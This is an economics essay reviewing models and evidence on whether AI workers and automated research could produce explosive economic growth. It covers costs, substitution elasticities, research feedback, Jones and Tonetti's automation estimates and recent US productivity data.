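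Building chip factories and data centres also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu say that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly, but the reduction is substantial under their own equations. If investment takes an average of two years to become working equipment, 30 percent growth falls to 21 percent, and 150 percent growth falls to 65 percent. Delays therefore matter most when AI is only just cheap enough for explosive growth.

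### What an AI worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu get their figure of $15,000 by estimating the cost of running software as efficient as the human brain. They use a best guess by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. In 2023 a leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 and could perform roughly four times as many operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, one chip could match the computation of 1.6 brains. They assume three years of use and another $30,000 for energy.

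On these numbers, one brain costs $37,500 over three years, or $12,500 a year. The $15,000 figure is therefore closer to a yearly cost, but the formula needs the full cost of adding a worker. Using $37,500 instead lowers growth from 30 to 16 percent.

Those prices are now three years old. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend of computing prices halving about every two and a half years. If the trend continued, the $37,500 cost has fallen to about $16,000, which gives growth of 28 percent. Their original result may therefore be roughly right for 2026, if a chip shortage hasn't pushed prices above the trend.

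The estimate of the brain's computing power is a larger source of uncertainty. Carlsmith's higher estimates are around 10^16 operations a second. If they are right, an AI worker would be ten times as expensive and the growth rate would be a fifth as high. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would have been unlikely at 2023 prices in that case.

We can also start from the price of agents that people already use. At OpenAI, the median researcher uses $2,400 of agents a day at list prices, and the average researcher's agents do 5.7 workdays of work a day. Dividing the two gives about $420 per agent workday, or $105,000 for a year of 250 workdays. The true average cost per workday is probably higher, because the heaviest users spend far more than the median. Even if we count only one year's cost, the formula gives growth of just 8 percent.

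This is about 20 times the yearly cost of the brain-based worker at estimated 2026 prices. List prices may include a large profit margin, and current models may use computing much less efficiently than the brain does. An agent may also produce much more or much less in an hour than a person does. These agents can't yet do most jobs, so the calculation shows only what their work would have to cost if they could.

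The model accounts for superhuman ability through the human-equivalent cost, which is the cost of running an AI divided by the number of average workers it replaces. If an agent that costs $105,000 a year did the work of 20 people, the cost per worker would be $5,250 a year, or about $16,000 over three years, and growth would again be just under 30 percent. Any advantage in speed, knowledge or learning lowers *c* in the same way, but nobody yet knows by how much.

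An AI could do more work than a person of equal ability by running all the time. The brain-based estimate includes the cost of computing all year round, but a person works only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. An AI running nonstop would therefore do the work of more than four people, which would cut the $16,000 to about $3,700 and raise growth to 80 percent before depreciation.

### Robots, chips and electricity

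So far, the cost of an AI worker covers thinking but not physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each, based on a 2015 source, but leave them out of their calculation because prices could fall a lot as production grows. Jones and Tonetti think nobody could do roughly half of all work remotely. If half of AI workers each needed a $100,000 robot, the average cost would rise from $16,000 to $66,000 and growth would fall from 28 to 11 percent. With $20,000 robots, growth would be about 20 percent. A robot that works day and night would cost less per human-equivalent worker, but only if it is as capable as a person with the same tools.

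Higher demand could also make chips more expensive. If this doubled the cost of an AI worker, growth would fall from 28 to 17 percent. High prices would encourage companies to build more chip factories, so the effect might fade after several years.

The world's chips could still run only a small number of AI workers compared with its human workforce. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates implying that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The world has about as many human researchers. The combined computing power of these chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. At that pace, they could run 180 million virtual workers by the middle of 2029, about as many workers as the United States employed in 2019, and match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers by early 2033.

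That pace is possible partly because chips are still a small part of the economy. Spending on all information processing equipment was less than 2 percent of US output in 2024, so it can grow much faster than output for several years. Building 3.5 billion AI workers at $16,000 each would cost $56 trillion, about half of what the world produces in a year. Once chips make up a large share of total investment, the number of chips can grow quickly only if output also grows quickly or chips keep getting cheaper.

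Electricity could run short sooner. If each AI worker needs one kilowatt for its chips and cooling, 180 million of them would use 180 gigawatts, more than a third of average US electricity consumption. An AI workforce as large as the world's human workforce would need about as much electricity as the world now generates, before counting robots.

In principle, there is plenty of energy. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But power stations and transmission lines can take years to build, so energy supply could temporarily hold growth below 30 percent.

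### Enough equipment for the new workers

The model's most questionable assumption is that AI workers could be quite productive with very little ordinary equipment, such as buildings, vehicles and tools. If an AI worker equivalent to a human costs $15,000, investors in the model buy only about $6,400 of other capital for each one. In 2019 the United States had about $390,000 of capital per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula allows AI workers to be productive with so little equipment because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 1.

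Most estimates of this elasticity are lower. Changing only the elasticity gives the following growth rates, again before depreciation and with a saving rate of 20 percent.

| Human-equivalent cost | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.7 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 17% | 11% |
| $1,500 | 150% | 36% | 16% |
| Nothing | no limit | 95% | 19% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even free AI workers would not cause explosive growth. A factory with unlimited staff could produce only about 3.3 times as much as it does today, so the economy would still have to save for years to build more factories. For growth to pass 30 percent, the saving rate would have to rise above 30 percent, and higher still after accounting for depreciation.

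Measured elasticities come from small changes in wages and the cost of machines, so they may be a poor guide to an economy with almost unlimited labour. With labour so cheap, firms could run buildings and machines day and night, and design equipment that uses fewer materials but takes more work to assemble and maintain. These changes would effectively raise the elasticity, but they would take time. Without new technology, cheap AI workers therefore seem likely to make growth much faster than today's, but explosive only under favourable assumptions.

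### When more output pays for more research

Better technology makes the same workers and equipment produce more, so doubling productivity would double every growth rate in the last table. In the hardest case, with an elasticity of 0.5 and free AI workers, growth would rise from 19 to 38 percent. AI workers can do research too, and a richer economy can pay for more of them.

Two numbers determine whether this feedback makes growth accelerate. The first is *r*, the return to research. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues published data for the US economy that imply an *r* of about 0.32, so doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. This estimate accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. The second number is *d*, the returns to scale on accumulable inputs, which are those that people can build. When *d* is 1, doubling all of these inputs doubles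 output.

Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if

*r* + *d* > 1

Suppose output rises by 1 percent, and the economy uses the extra income to increase both research and accumulable inputs by 1 percent. The added research then raises output by 0.32 percent, and the added inputs raise it by *d* percent. If these gains total more than 1 percent, each round of investment raises output by more than the last.

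| Accumulable inputs | *d* | *r* + *d* | What happens to the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.3 | 0.62 | It fades |
| Machines and AI workers, with 5% of income going to natural resources | 0.95 | 1.27 | It grows |
| Machines and AI workers, with no fixed inputs | 1 | 1.32 | It grows |

This condition is called increasing returns, because doubling all the inputs that can be accumulated, including technology, more than doubles output. Growth would accelerate even if *d* were as low as 0.69, for example because inputs that nobody can increase received 31 percent of income.

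How quickly growth accelerates depends on how fast the economy is already growing, so the condition alone doesn't determine when growth would reach 30 percent. If AI workers already made output grow by 30 percent a year, research spending could grow equally fast, and productivity would eventually rise by about 9 percent a year. The growth rate would then double in about eight years. An economy growing at 3 percent would take much longer to accelerate, even if it met the same condition.

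### Why growth accelerated in the past

Davidson argues that this feedback has happened before. For most of history, more output meant more food and therefore more people, who had more ideas and produced still more output. The growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

The feedback ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since 1900. If people could use output to build AI workers, more output would again lead to more labour, and Davidson thinks growth would accelerate again.

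Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model to 12,000 years of data, and it puts the first year of explosive growth at 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson doesn't treat this as a forecast, because the model assumes that more output still leads to more people. He thinks such models become relevant again only if AI can replace human workers.

The historical evidence is suggestive but thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that the more people a region had in 10,000 BCE, the better its technology was in 1500. The theory predicts this pattern, but five regions is a small sample. Roodman's model also fails to predict how suddenly growth rose around the Industrial Revolution. Such a sudden rise fits better with a single jump caused by some other change, such as better institutions, which would give less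 reason to expect another jump.

Davidson thinks there is more than a one in three chance that AI robots able to do all human work would cause explosive growth. In the survey of growth forecasts he cites, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the experts weren't asked about advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

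### Whether automating AI research is enough

AI may take over research long before it can cook, build or care for people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. This raises the question of whether growth could become explosive while people still do much of the other work.

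If people remain essential in production, automating research in general probably wouldn't cause explosive growth, because the feedback would have to come from research alone and *r* would have to be above 1. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with an *r* of about a third, automating all research would raise long-run productivity growth by only half, from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it. Progress could still be rapid for a time as companies devote large amounts of computing power to research, and that progress could help them automate production.

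Several differences between AI and human researchers could raise *r*. The average ability of human researchers falls as more people go into research, but developers can copy the best AI system as often as they like. One study that allows for this puts *r* at about 0.6. Wider knowledge and less duplicated effort among AI researchers could also raise *r*.

Returns are much higher in computing. The efficiency of computer chips has doubled about every 18 months, while the number of chip researchers has grown a fifth as fast. This implies an *r* of about 5 if other industries contributed nothing. In AI software, the computing power needed for a given ability has roughly halved each year. That improvement is faster than the growth in the number of researchers, so *r* is above 1 there too.

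If *r* is 1.2, doubling the research effort makes AI software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, who make the next round of improvements even larger. If *r* is 0.8, the first doubling produces only 1.7 times as many researchers, and progress slows.

A shortage of computing power for experiments raises the value of *r* needed for software progress to accelerate. In Greenblatt's formula, where research labour has an exponent of 0.55, *r* would have to exceed about 1.8 if that computing power stayed fixed. The estimates for software make acceleration plausible but are too low to make it likely on their own.

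Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) connect the separate research fields in one model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Better software helps researchers design chips, better chips let them run more AI, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning it accelerates without limit, if these technological and economic feedbacks together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

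In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite. Real output would reach some limit first, so the result is better read as a sharp acceleration in growth within those years.

This is the best argument that AI research could trigger explosive growth before AI can do every job. It is more convincing than a calculation for software alone because it includes feedback from other industries, but it depends on recent trends continuing while AI becomes far more capable.

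Trammell and Korinek describe two obstacles that better software would not remove. AI may need data from real work, and that data may grow only as fast as the economy does. Companies may also limit their own research, because a company profits from an invention only until someone replaces it with a better one. If inventions arrive too quickly, developing them may no longer pay. This second obstacle is weaker where governments fund research or companies keep their discoveries secret.

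### Inputs that people cannot build

Land, minerals and energy could still limit an economy with plenty of AI workers. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and that this share isn't clearly rising. If the share stays at 5 percent and all work is automated, output would grow 20 times as fast as productivity, compared with 1.5 times today. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would then raise output by 20 percent a year, and productivity growth of 1.5 percent would raise it by more than 30 percent.

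Natural resources' share might not stay at 5 percent. In the short run, firms often can't use more machines to make up for missing energy. If resources were fixed and the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs were 0.5, output could rise at most 20-fold, enough for about 11 years of 30 percent growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, output could rise at most about 3.6-fold, enough for roughly five years. Natural resources are therefore more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it from starting.

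Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the chance of an unknown obstacle. Economic growth has become about 30 times as fast since the agricultural era, and one major new obstacle has appeared in that time, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of meeting another before growth becomes ten times faster still. They consider this too high, partly because the stock of AI workers could grow quickly even if research stalled, and settle on 10 to 33 percent. Both estimates are little more than guesses because they rely on a single past obstacle.

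Some work, such as leading a religious service or playing professional sport, may stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that this applies to 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. Even if it applied to 25 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one third, they find that output could rise about eightfold, which would be explosive if it happened within eight years.

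### Using the models far outside their data

Growth models describe economies that have grown by a few percent a year, and no one has tested them at 30 percent. China's long boom averaged about 10 percent a year and relied partly on technology that other countries had already developed. Davidson replies that the same objection would have been wrong in the past, since growth of 0.3 percent a year in 1400 and 3 percent in 1900 were each faster than any growth before them.

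This reply shows that record growth is possible, but it doesn't make the models' numbers reliable. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the same theory explains why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed. But economists knew about the slowdown when they developed the theory, so explaining it is a weaker test than predicting it would have been.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that high confidence in explosive growth is unjustified. They also think that a probability below 20 percent is unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks, because so many different models produce explosive growth. The agreement among these models is weaker evidence than it appears, since most of them share the assumption that investors can keep adding workers and equipment without costs rising steeply.

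### More workers without better products

When a country's population doubles, its output may also double, but the average person is no richer. With AI workers, the extra output goes to the same number of people. For output to grow tenfold, the average person would have to consume or invest ten times as much. A family that already has a cook gains little from a second one, so extra workers making familiar products may soon add less value.

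Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this. But they reply that most people live far below the standard of the richest, and that raising everyone to that standard would require no new inventions. They say this would increase output by orders of magnitude in most countries.

The reply holds only for a limited time. If raising everyone to the average US standard of living took six times today's world output, growth of 30 percent a year would reach that level in less than seven years. Raising output 30-fold, to give everyone a wealthy person's comforts, would take about 13 years. Some of those comforts, such as a house in the best part of a city, are valuable mainly because few people can have them, and no number of AI workers could supply them to everyone.

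Longer periods of explosive growth would therefore need new and better products. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that if AI can't speed up research, explosive growth would be significantly harder.

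## Simulating how fast the gains arrive

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, world output rises 10,000-fold when AI does 99 percent of tasks for free and σ is 0.5. If that increase took 80 years, growth would average only about 12 percent a year. Whether growth ever passes 30 percent depends on how fast automation proceeds and when the gains come.

When tasks are complements, meaning σ is below 1, steady automation brings slow growth at first and most of the gain at the end. The table shows what happens in Erdil and Besiroglu's model if AI takes over an equal share of all tasks every year until it does 99 percent of them.

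| Average growth a year | AI's work is free, σ = 0.5 | AI is 100 times cheaper, σ = 0.5 | AI is 100 times cheaper, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–20 | 2.9% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Years 21–40 | 4.1% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Years 41–60 | 7.0% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Years 61–80 | 38% | 12% | 5.9% |
| All 80 years | 12% | 5.7% | 5.9% |

Automating the first 1 percent of tasks makes little difference, because people still have to do the other 99 percent. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves the work left for people, which quadruples output if AI's work is free. Growth in the simulation is therefore only 3 or 4 percent for the first 40 years, with little sign of the later acceleration.

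Growth passes 30 percent only in the last seven years in the first column and never in the second, where it peaks at about 21 percent in the final year. With a task gain of 100, output rises 84-fold in total, and growth would average 30 percent only if that rise took less than 17 years.

### Steady growth from continuing automation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones asked how automation could continue for two centuries without speeding up growth. Their answer is that machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks people still do, rather than of all tasks.

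Suppose the fraction is 1 percent a year and σ is 0.5. People still do 37 percent of their original tasks after 100 years and 13 percent after 200. Each year machines take over fewer tasks than the year before, but each of those tasks matters more because fewer are left. The two effects cancel out, and output per person grows by a steady 2 percent a year.

In the economists' simulation, capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about one third, even as machines take over nearly all tasks. Workers still earn two thirds of income because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

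This result requires that machines never get better at the tasks they already do, an assumption Aghion and colleagues call too extreme. In a second simulation, they also let technology improve by 2 percent a year and set the pace of automation so that capital's share stays constant. Growth then accelerates. A third simulation alternates 30 years of automation with 30 years of none, and produces a period of slow growth and a high capital share that superficially resembles recent US experience.

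Steady growth also requires automation to be slow enough for investment to keep up. If people invest 20 percent of output, machines lose 5 percent of their value a year and σ is 0.5, the formula for capital's long-run share of income gives 35 percent when growth is 2 percent and 75 percent when it is 10 percent. At 15 percent growth, capital receives all income. Automating tasks even faster would then add nothing, because the economy could not build machines quickly enough to perform them.

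### When growth explodes

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output is always finite. In the second, output becomes infinite by a particular date.

The first kind can occur once machines do every task in producing goods. Growth then equals the rate of technological progress, plus the fraction of output invested times what a dollar of machines produces in a year, minus depreciation. Suppose technology improves by 2 percent a year, people invest 20 percent of output, machines initially produce half their value each year and depreciation is 5 percent. Growth starts at 7 percent and rises as machines improve. It takes about 60 years to reach 30 percent, so explosive growth can arrive slowly even with full automation.

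The second kind can occur when machines do all research. New ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. The economists' example assumes that each discovery makes the next one easier. The data that Jones and Tonetti use imply that each discovery makes the next one harder, so automating research alone would not be enough to produce this kind of growth in their model.

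Output can become infinite even if people keep some tasks, but only if σ is at least 1. In an example with σ at 1, machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, and growth explodes if new ideas raise output enough. When σ is below 1, the half that people keep would eventually limit growth.

### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

All of these results take the pace of automation as given. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) bases that pace on US history. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest version on 23 November 2026, but the method and estimates described here are from the March version, which says its numbers may change.

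Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated, after considering hiring research assistants to do it. They first asked the tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens in car making. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that existed in 1950. They then asked what fraction of each task firms had automated in years about a decade apart, and averaged the answers.

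By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Firms therefore automated about 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year. The two economists use this rate to work out how fast machines improved. With σ at 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks explains slightly more than all of the growth in labour's productivity, so people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth together contributed about −0.1 points a year. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, so faster improvement in machines must account for about 1.3 points. Machines received 35 percent of income, so they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

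The calculation assumes that firms tend to automate tasks that use more labour than average. This is plausible because machines are often good at work that people find hard, such as long calculations. If firms automated tasks that use even more labour than assumed, the gap would be wider, so the result is a minimum.

The table shows the results by sector. The last column gives the share of total factor productivity growth that each sector would have lost if firms had automated no more tasks after the starting year.

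| Sector and starting year | Human tasks automated each year | Machines improved faster than people by at least | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail, 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

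The figure is as high as 87 percent, even though machines keep improving in this calculation, because they improve only at the third of tasks they already did in 1950. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to almost zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 percent. Making them even cheaper would hardly reduce firms' costs.

How much past growth was due to automation depends on what counts as automation. In this model, switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing, while freezing automation in 1950 removes most of the growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's contribution at "around half". The two economists compare the problem to asking how much new firms contribute to growth. Apple and Google contributed little in their first year, but a great deal if everything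 they did later counts.

The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If firms automated tasks at half the rate it reported, the minimum gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the evidence that machines improved faster than people would nearly disappear. Changing σ matters less. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the gap from 2.2 to 6.2 points and the lost growth from 57 to 134 percent. A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen without further automation.

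Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors, but not a consistent tendency to call tasks automated too early or too late. Checking a sample of tasks against industry records would be a better test.

### Two simulations of the future

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Each year the economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. When a machine becomes cheaper than a person at a task, firms switch. The extra output pays for more research, which leads to more automation, a feedback loop that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

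In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the private business sector since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster, as they have in the computer industry. In both, σ is 0.3, people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, and ideas become harder to find. The 0.5 percent is a guess that the economists say they made by introspection.

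If machines improve as they have in the past, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant 2 percent growth. If all machines improve like computers, growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

Infinite income is impossible, so the date when growth passes 30 percent is more meaningful. Extending the acceleration between 2030 and 2040 puts that date at around 2052. But the US economy did not start growing by 4.2 percent a year in 2020. If machines began to improve this fast in 2026 instead, the date would move to the late 2050s.

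Each simulation has three versions, which differ in whether machines can eventually do every task. In the first, machines take over the last task on a definite date. In the second, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the third, people always keep about 3 percent of tasks, so growth eventually falls back towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

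If machines improve at the same pace as in the past, income follows almost the same path in all three versions for the next 75 years, so growth data from the coming decades could not show whether an explosion lies ahead. If they instead improve at the computer industry's pace, the versions separate within about 40 years, and tasks that are never automated prevent infinite income.

### The measure of increasing returns

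Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. It can be written as

Φ = *r* × (*p* + *m* × *k*/(1 − *k*))

where *r* is the return to research, *p* and *m* are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and *k* is capital's long-run share of income. The term *k*/(1 − *k*) allows for investors using part of the extra output to build more machines.

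In both simulations, *r* is one third, *p* is 0.5 and *k*/(1 − *k*) is about 0.57. If machines improve as in the past, *m* is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. If they improve like computers, *m* is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

When Φ is above 1, each round of feedback is stronger than the last and growth explodes. When it is below 1, growth settles at Φ × *n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1 percent a year, the long-run rate is 19 percent. The economy would take far more than a century to reach that rate, because feedback builds up very slowly when Φ is this close to 1.

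The 19 percent is not a reliable forecast. It would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 32 percent if Φ were 0.97, and the historical data are far too imprecise to tell these values apart. If population stopped growing, the formula would give no long-run growth.

An approximation in the paper shows how much depends on the measured rate of automation:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + *x*/(1 − σ)) / 3

Here *x* is the percentage of the tasks still done by people that firms automate each year. With σ at 0.3, Φ reaches 1 when *x* is 1.75, and the estimate of *x* for private business is 1.7. A small error in ChatGPT's answers could therefore change the long-run outcome from steady to explosive growth. If the true rate were half the estimate, Φ would be less than 0.6.

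Such an error would matter much less for the next few decades. Even when Φ is 2.06, output takes about 40 years to become infinite, because growth cannot explode until machines have taken over nearly all the bottleneck tasks.

### What changed between versions

Jones and Tonetti have revised their numbers repeatedly. The table shows how the main results of the simulations changed during 2026.

| Version | σ | Extra income in 2040 and 2060 if machines improve as in the past | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
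|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 4% and 19% | – |
| March | 0.3 | 3% and 13% | 9.6% |
| Slides, May | – | 4% and 15% | 13.0% |
| July, according to Bayesian Investor | 0.2 | – | 13% |

In the January version, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and freezing automation in 1950 removed essentially all later productivity growth. In the March version, the gap fell to at least 3 percentage points, and the freeze removed 87 percent of later growth. Most of the change comes from lowering σ, because the March version gives results close to January's when σ is 0.5.

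Jones's February slides still showed growth rising to 4.3 percent late this century if machines improve as in the past. In his May slides, it rises to only 3.0 percent. But for the simulation based on computers, extending the May path in the same way as before puts growth above 30 percent around 2047, about five years earlier than in March.

A lower σ should slow growth, so if the July figures are right, other changes must have more than offset it. The slow path has been fairly stable, with extra income in 2060 between 13 and 19 percent in every version. The fast path is less certain, because a difference of a few percentage points in 2040 growth shifts the date of the explosion by several years.

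### A faster clock

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects firms to automate work sooner than Jones and Tonetti's historical data suggest. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they would need about 135 years to take over nine tenths of the tasks people do now. Even at the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, they would need 55 years.

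GATE, a model of AI investment by the forecasting group Epoch AI, bases the speed of automation on how much computing power investors buy rather than on a historical rate. Higher output pays for more chips, developers use them to train AI models that can do more tasks, and those AI models raise output again. GATE also includes costs for expanding too quickly, so investors can't build everything at once.

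GATE also allows the task gain, λ, to change over time. It rises as chips get cheaper and software improves, while larger training runs increase the share of tasks to which it applies.

As a simplified example, suppose every tenfold increase in training lets AI do another 10 percent of all tasks, and developers achieve such an increase every two years, so that AI does all tasks after 20 years. If AI is 100 times cheaper than people and σ is 0.5, growth averages 13 percent a year in the first decade and 41 percent in the second, passing 30 percent in year 16. If each tenfold increase takes four years instead, growth doesn't pass 30 percent until year 38.

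The gains still come late, as they do whenever tasks are complements, but they now arrive in the 2040s instead of the next century. This is why GATE can produce explosive growth even though it includes bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti list Epoch AI's 2025 work among studies that show explosive growth is theoretically possible, and contrast these with their own use of industry data. The implied criticism is fair, because nobody has measured how many more tasks AI can do after each tenfold increase in training. The relationship may also be quite different for physical work, where robots and their parts could be scarcer than computing power. But Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to contain much evidence about the kind of AI that GATE describes.

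If full automation required 1,000 times more computing power than GATE estimates, the example above would take only six more years, provided computing power kept growing tenfold every two years. But that growth becomes much harder to sustain once chips make up a large part of all investment, so the delay could be far longer.

Korinek and colleagues also assume a pace of AI progress. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent that year. Charles Jones co-wrote both this study and the one with Tonetti, in which the fastest growth is 13 percent, in 2040. The results differ mostly because of the studies' different assumptions about how quickly AI will take over tasks.

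Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, object to fast timelines in general. They think AI's abilities are already exploding, but that the economic effects will come with "long and variable lags". They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. One forecast they dispute comes from Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

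Their baseline is still at least twice the usual US rate. By 2040, though, it would be closer to growth in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation (a little over 2 percent) than in their fast one (roughly 10 to 13 percent). Explosive growth could still come later if growth were 4 to 5 percent until then. In the 80-year example with free AI, growth averaged only 4 percent in the second 20 years, well before the explosion.

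## Checking an estimate against economic data

Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has risen by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947.

Total output has grown unevenly. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts earlier rates, including 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Growth averaged about 2.2 percent over the latest four quarters.

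The table adds each forecast of AI's effect on labour productivity to two possible rates of growth without AI. The forecasts are averages over about ten years, and the effect could be smaller at the start.

| Forecast | AI's contribution | Total if growth without AI is 1.5% | Total if growth without AI is 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.12 points | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Haskel | up to 1.0 | up to 2.5% | up to 3.2% |
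| Anthropic, January 2026 | 1.0–1.2 | 2.5–2.7% | 3.2–3.4% |
| Aghion and Bunel | about 1.2 | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | 3.3% | 4.0% |

Productivity actually grew 2.4 percent. That is close to Acemoglu's forecast if it would have grown 2.2 percent without AI, and close to Haskel's if it would have grown 1.5 percent. Productivity growth alone therefore can't show which forecast is right, even though one is eight times the other.

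The simulations of faster growth are also still hard to test. Jones and Tonetti's slow path is almost the same as ordinary growth for decades, and their fast path may only now be starting. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues can be tested soonest, because it requires growth to reach 15 percent by 2030. Two or three more years of ordinary growth would rule it out.

### Separating AI from everything else

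Much of the recent improvement came too early for generative AI to have caused it. Imas summarises a March 2026 analysis by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, in which productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year over six years and 2.5 percent a year over the last two, so growth in the first four years must have averaged just under 2.1 percent. Few firms used generative AI in those four years, yet growth was already more than half a percentage point above the 2007–2019 rate. It rose by only about 0.4 points more while generative AI spread.

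In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve similarly judge that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement mostly reflects earlier causes. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

The clearest sign of a gain is in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. If the sector produces 6 percent of US output, the extra 6 percentage points would add nearly 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy. But part of the increase probably comes from companies filling data centres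 with expensive equipment that needs few staff, and that isn't evidence that AI makes other work cheaper.

Investment in data centres also raises output directly, whether or not AI is useful. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates this effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went to imports, which don't count as US output. Furman estimates that the construction boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with it. He leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, which he thinks is starting to appear but is "debatable and not large".

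*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries that use AI heavily with the rest, before and after 2021. In its main test, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. The results are weaker if AI is assumed to have become widespread at a different date. The data end in 2023, and firms that had only tried AI count as users, so this is weak evidence about today's systems.

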